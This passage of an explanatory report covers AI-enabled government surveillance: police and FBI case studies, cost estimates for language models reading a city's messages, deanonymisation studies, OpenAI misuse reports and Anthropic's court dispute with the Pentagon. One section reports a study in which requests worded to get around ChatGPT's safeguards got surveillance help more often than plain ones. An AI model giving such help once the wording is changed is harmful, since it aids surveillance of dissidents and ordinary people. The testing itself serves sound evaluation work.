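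New Orleans had a more serious failure. A 2022 city law allowed police to use facial recognition only to search for suspects in certain serious crimes and required reports to the council. From 2023, officers received automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, while the *Post* was investigating. The private network could keep scanning because the law applied only to the city.

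A supplier can also refuse some uses, as the AI company Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, but a government can then look for another supplier.

### How each country finds and corrects abuse

The time between a new use, its disclosure and a limit on it differs greatly between the cases:

| Case | New use began | Public learned of it | Main limits introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | 2020 | January 2021 | February 2021 |
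| Improper FBI searches | about 2016 | October 2019 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Bulk US phone records | late 2001 | June 2013 (official confirmation) | 2015 |
| Xinjiang platform | about 2016 | February 2018 | None known |

Singapore was fastest, mainly because ministers control both the police and a large majority in Parliament and wanted residents to keep using the app. That concentration of power is also a weakness. Residents learned of the new use only because a member of Parliament asked about it and a minister answered truthfully, and the government then wrote its own limits. If ministers had said nothing, residents would have had no obvious way to find out.

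The United States has many more ways to discover abuse, including judges, inspectors general, journalists with public records requests, and defendants who can demand evidence. These work fairly quickly for local police, whose search logs are often public records, but have taken years for secret federal programmes. American checks also depend on people whom a president can sometimes remove, as happened with the oversight board.

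In China, the party's corruption cases and lawsuits against companies do not challenge policies that the leadership supports. Evidence about Xinjiang came from leaked files, foreign researchers and people who had left the country. In 2022 someone offered to sell what appeared to be a Shanghai police database, with records on as many as a billion people. Censors blocked discussion of it on Chinese social media, so many of the people whose records were exposed may never have learned that they were at risk of fraud.

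### What case reports leave out

A collection of cases cannot show how common misuse is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation examined logs of about 12 million searches, and fewer than one in 10,000 openly mentioned a protest. Protest-related searches could be rare, or most officers running them could have given vaguer reasons. The FBI's own records have the same limitation. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations in assessments, which are early inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. It told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that self-reporting probably misses some violations (GAO, 2026).

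Comparing countries by their number of known cases is even less reliable, because the number depends on how often anyone finds out:

known cases = actual cases × share discovered

The long list of American cases in this section is partly a sign that Americans can find and publish them. In the 2025 press freedom index from Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends journalists, the United States ranked 57th of 180 countries, Singapore 123rd and China 178th. Singapore's short list may reflect careful officials, or a press that rarely gets leaked police records. A country with fewer known cases can have more in total. To use invented numbers, if outsiders discover one case in five in one country and one in 1,000 in another, 50 known cases in the first would mean 250 in total, while ten in the second would mean 10,000.

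Known cases are also unusually bad or unusually easy to prove. The jailing of a pregnant woman makes the news, but a wrong alert that leads police to stop and release a driver usually does not. Searches that helped someone appear even less often in case reports, since police have no reason to publicise most routine successes. Auditors could correct for this by taking a random sample of searches each year, checking each one against the case file and publishing the share that broke the rules. The Justice Department already reviews every recorded FBI search for an American, so it could publish such a figure now, but the figure would still leave out searches run through uncounted tools.

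## Tests, incident reports and cost estimates of AI surveillance

Governments have long been able to collect more than their staff could read, which limited both the usefulness of surveillance and the harm it could do. A police chief who uses plate readers to follow a former girlfriend has to run each search, and an FBI analyst has to read the results. Language models, which can interpret and write ordinary text, now remove much of that limit. A government could use them to read a whole city's messages for very little money. There is far less evidence about how agencies use these models, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of their effect on crime or terrorism.

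### The cost of reading a city's messages

If each of a city's 5 million people sent 40 short messages a day, they would send 200 million in total. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At 25 tokens a message, that would be 5 billion tokens a day.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5 nano, at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. At those prices, reading the city's messages would cost $250 a day. A one-token answer to each message, such as a score for how suspicious it seemed, would add $80. If people read the messages instead, at five seconds each, the work would take nearly 35,000 staff on eight-hour shifts every day.

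| Way of reading 200 million messages | Assumptions | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Five seconds a message, $20 an hour | $5.6 million |
| Small model | One-token answer | $330 |
| Small model with instructions | 200 extra tokens with every message | $2,330 |

The cheapest version comes to about 2.4 cents per resident a year, compared with the $140 Bostrom estimated for a system that would film and record everyone. The 2.4-cent figure excludes storage, engineers, photographs and voice calls. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be about $12 million a year, roughly what Chicago paid for its gunshot sensors.

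The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $330 task would cost about $25 after one year. Because the estimate is for a fixed level of performance, the price of the smallest models may not fall that quickly. An agency might instead get a much better model for the same money.

Checking the results costs more than reading the messages. If the model wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, there would be 200,000 false positives a day, and reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 2,100 people. A stronger model could check the flagged messages first by reading everything each sender had written that week, which would cost about $2,800 a day at $2 per million tokens. If it dismissed 99 percent of the false positives, 21 people could review the rest. Nobody outside the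 agencies knows whether real systems could perform this well, and the second model would also dismiss some real threats.

The calculation assumes that the government can get the messages. Encryption and law now limit this kind of surveillance more than cost does. Chinese authorities can obtain WeChat conversations, but Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that the companies have no readable copy to hand over. American agencies generally need a judge's order to intercept messages between people inside the country.

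Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, reaches a similar conclusion after interviewing police, former intelligence officers and people in AI companies. Ball, who reported on the Snowden leaks for the *Guardian*, recalls that the NSA collected more data than it could analyse. The article opens with a hypothetical future in which AI accounts run by the FBI join protesters' chat groups.

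### Linking records and identifying anonymous writers

Police databases usually link records that share an identifier, such as a name or an identity number. China's police already have a number that connects a person's phone, train tickets and online accounts. American records are more scattered, and a license plate scan, a tax return and an anonymous post may have no identifier in common. A language model can use details in ordinary text, such as a job, a street or a child's school, to suggest which records belong to the same person. Language models may add more to surveillance in the United States than in China, because scattered records used to give Americans some protection.

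In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested whether software could identify who wrote unsigned blog posts. Using a collection of blogs by 100,000 authors, it named the right person about 20 percent of the time. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer personal details, such as where someone lived, from Reddit comments, and that up to 85 percent of the models' first guesses were correct.

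In a 2026 study, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues matched accounts under false names to real profiles or to other accounts. Their best system found up to 68 percent of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. Researchers can check a match only if they already know who the person is, so they tend to study people who have linked their own accounts or made little effort to hide. An error rate of one in ten is also high for police work. If an agency used such a system to identify who wrote each of 10,000 posts, it would name the wrong person for about 1,000.

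### Reports of use

The most specific reports of misuse come from OpenAI, which can see what its customers ask for. In February 2025 it banned accounts that appeared to come from China and had used ChatGPT to fix code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass information about them to the Chinese authorities, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026). The users also had ChatGPT draft sales pitches and translate protest announcements. OpenAI thought the tool ran on a model that Meta published for anyone to download. If so, banning the accounts would not have stopped it.

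In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The proposal does not show that anyone built the system. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and cannot see how agencies use their own models. Its reports show that people connected with Chinese surveillance have found chatbots useful for writing code and documents, but not how many messages Chinese police read with AI.

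Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested how ChatGPT's public website responded to 110 surveillance requests. The requests covered seven areas, including planning camera networks and profiling individuals. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 worded to get around its safeguards. Some replies that began as refusals still contained useful guidance.

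Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT, and some described ordinary technical tasks, such as recognising faces across several cameras, so the 60 percent success rate for plain requests is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The study didn't test whether the advice worked. A national intelligence agency has its own engineers and would gain little from a paragraph of advice, but a small police force or an abusive employer might gain more.

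It is harder to find out what intelligence agencies do. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) relies on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to analyse large amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably map relationships and predict people's movements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI for tasks such as summarising documents and finding important information in large datasets.

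Privacy International also suggests that AI may change surveillance as much as the spread of unencrypted internet use did in the 1990s. This is plausible on cost grounds, but the group acknowledges that its evidence is mostly inference. It has firmer evidence that outsiders have few ways to check how British intelligence agencies use AI, because the law exempts the agencies from many of the rules on it.

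Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems in six countries, including Flock's plate readers, British facial recognition vans and Xinjiang's police platform. They found that similar features help authoritarian practices in democracies and dictatorships, though they had expected large differences. These features include officials using administrative data for law enforcement and users failing to carry out human checks meant to prevent mistakes. They chose systems with plenty of public documentation in English, so the comparison cannot show how common these problems are. Most of the six rely on image recognition or scoring, and language models could make the problems better or worse.

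### What public safety could gain

Language models could reduce false positives by using context. They usually would not flag "that party was the bomb" as a threat, as a keyword filter would. Reading content can also correct errors made by analysing metadata alone. An NSA programme called SKYNET, unrelated to China's camera network of the same name, used phone metadata to score 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan for possible links to terrorism, according to Hussain. Leaked slides showed that one of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who met militants as part of the job. Software that read Zaidan's messages might have identified Zaidan as a journalist, but reading them would have intruded further on Zaidan's privacy.

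Investigations could also become faster. An officer with a warrant for a phone containing 100,000 messages would need more than three working weeks to read them at five seconds each. A small model could read them for about 13 cents at the 2025 price, and the officer could check the passages it picked out. This would help targeted surveillance as much as mass surveillance, and a police force that can search its suspects' phones properly has less reason to collect everybody else's messages.

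Some defenders argue that software could protect privacy by discarding irrelevant messages before any person sees them. This works only if agencies must delete what the software rejects and someone outside the agency can check that they do. Most people would probably mind software filtering their messages less than an officer reading them. An agency would also have less excuse to store everything, because software can judge a message's relevance when it arrives. But easier analysis also makes old data more valuable, since officials can search it again whenever they become interested in something new.

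Police could measure these benefits without publishing secrets. For example, a large force could give a language model to half its detective teams, chosen at random, and compare how many cases each half solved and how many innocent people it questioned. The 268-city study of facial recognition provides little evidence about software that reads messages.

### The loss of a practical limit

In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police rarely followed someone for a month because it took too many officers. China's police also have far too few officers to follow everyone on their watch lists. Software cannot replace officers outside a dissident's home, but it could read the messages of everyone on the lists and choose where to send officers.

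Staff also limit abuse because they can refuse an order or tell someone about it, as Edward Snowden did when he was a contractor with access to the NSA's systems. With AI, a programme that once needed thousands of people to read messages might need a few dozen, so fewer people could object. The efficiency that helps police find a bomber would also help a ruler find the organisers of a strike. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police already buy facial recognition after unrest, and some would probably buy cheap software for reading messages for the same purpose.

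Errors may also become harder to contest. An officer who writes a report can answer questions about it in court, but a model can give a convincing explanation for a flag that does not reflect how the model reached the result, and the company may keep the details secret. If several agencies use the same model, they may repeat its mistake and take one another's agreement as confirmation. Detroit police made a similar error when they treated a photo identification as independent support for a false face match.

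Requiring a person to approve each decision helps only if that person has the time and information to disagree. In July 2026 Justice Department lawyers told a federal court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates physical equipment, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. They were arguing that the government should be free to reject a supplier it did not trust. But if the Pentagon cannot fully evaluate a model, someone the model wrongly flags will find it much harder to do so.

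### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In that case, the AI company Anthropic was suing the government in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the use of Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

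In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon held that elected and appointed officials should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

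On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger national security, or to use emergency production powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hours later OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and that the Pentagon agreed with this principle.

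Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models, but Lin found that the company had no access to them once the military had installed them. She also ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

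On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

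On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

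### What "all lawful uses" would allow

Both rulings were about how the government treated a supplier, and neither settled which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful. If all mass surveillance of Americans were already illegal, as Parnell said, Anthropic's restriction would have had no practical effect on the Pentagon. The Pentagon may have objected only to a company setting the terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power", which supports this explanation.

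American law permits much that many people would call mass surveillance, including warrantless searches for Americans' names in messages collected under Section 702. Agencies can buy location data, anyone can read public posts, and most courts have not stopped police from searching license plate scans. No general federal rule requires a warrant to combine these sources, so an agency could use a language model to build detailed files on millions of Americans from data it obtained legally.

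Judges might still find that such a file violates the Fourth Amendment. In *Carpenter*, the phone-location case, the Supreme Court based its ruling partly on how much such records reveal about a person's life. Courts could fairly naturally extend that reasoning to a combination of databases, but someone would first have to learn that the file existed and bring a case. Until then, under a contract that allows "all lawful uses," it is mostly the government's own lawyers who decide whether such a file is lawful.

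### Limits by contract and by law

A company can write a contract in weeks, whereas Congress may take years to pass a law. Anthropic's terms named a specific use and took effect before any legislature had voted on the subject. But Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon could also switch suppliers, and by June it had completed about two-thirds of its move to others, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

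The appeals court's ruling may discourage other companies from setting limits. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is an interested party, but a supplier that refuses a use does now face a greater risk of losing government business. A company in China would have even less room to refuse, because the National Intelligence Law requires it to help.

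The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed briefs in support of Anthropic, does not think contracts should set these limits. EFF argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress has left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies". The Pentagon's argument against a company veto also supports having a legislature decide how far surveillance may go, if the agency should not decide that itself.

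One approach would extend warrant rules to data that agencies buy, as the bill that stalled in the Senate in 2024 would have done. Another would require a warrant before an agency combines several databases to build a file on an American, even if it obtained each one lawfully. The second rule would restore some of the protection people had when their records were scattered. It would also slow some urgent investigations, so it would need an emergency exception, with a judge reviewing each use soon afterwards.

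A more ambitious law could treat software reading a message the same as an officer reading it. This would stop agencies from claiming that a message is not searched unless a person sees it. But a strict version could also ban filters that delete irrelevant messages, which might leave officers more private data to read. Congress could exempt software that deletes a message and keeps no record of its contents, and require a warrant for any system that reports on the sender.

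Laws on AI may not cover the agencies with the most data. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts some police uses of facial recognition but excludes systems used only for national security, and British rules have similar gaps. In the United States, lawmakers who want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages will have their next opportunity when Section 702 comes up for renewal, and they could write the rule to cover searches by software as well as by analysts.
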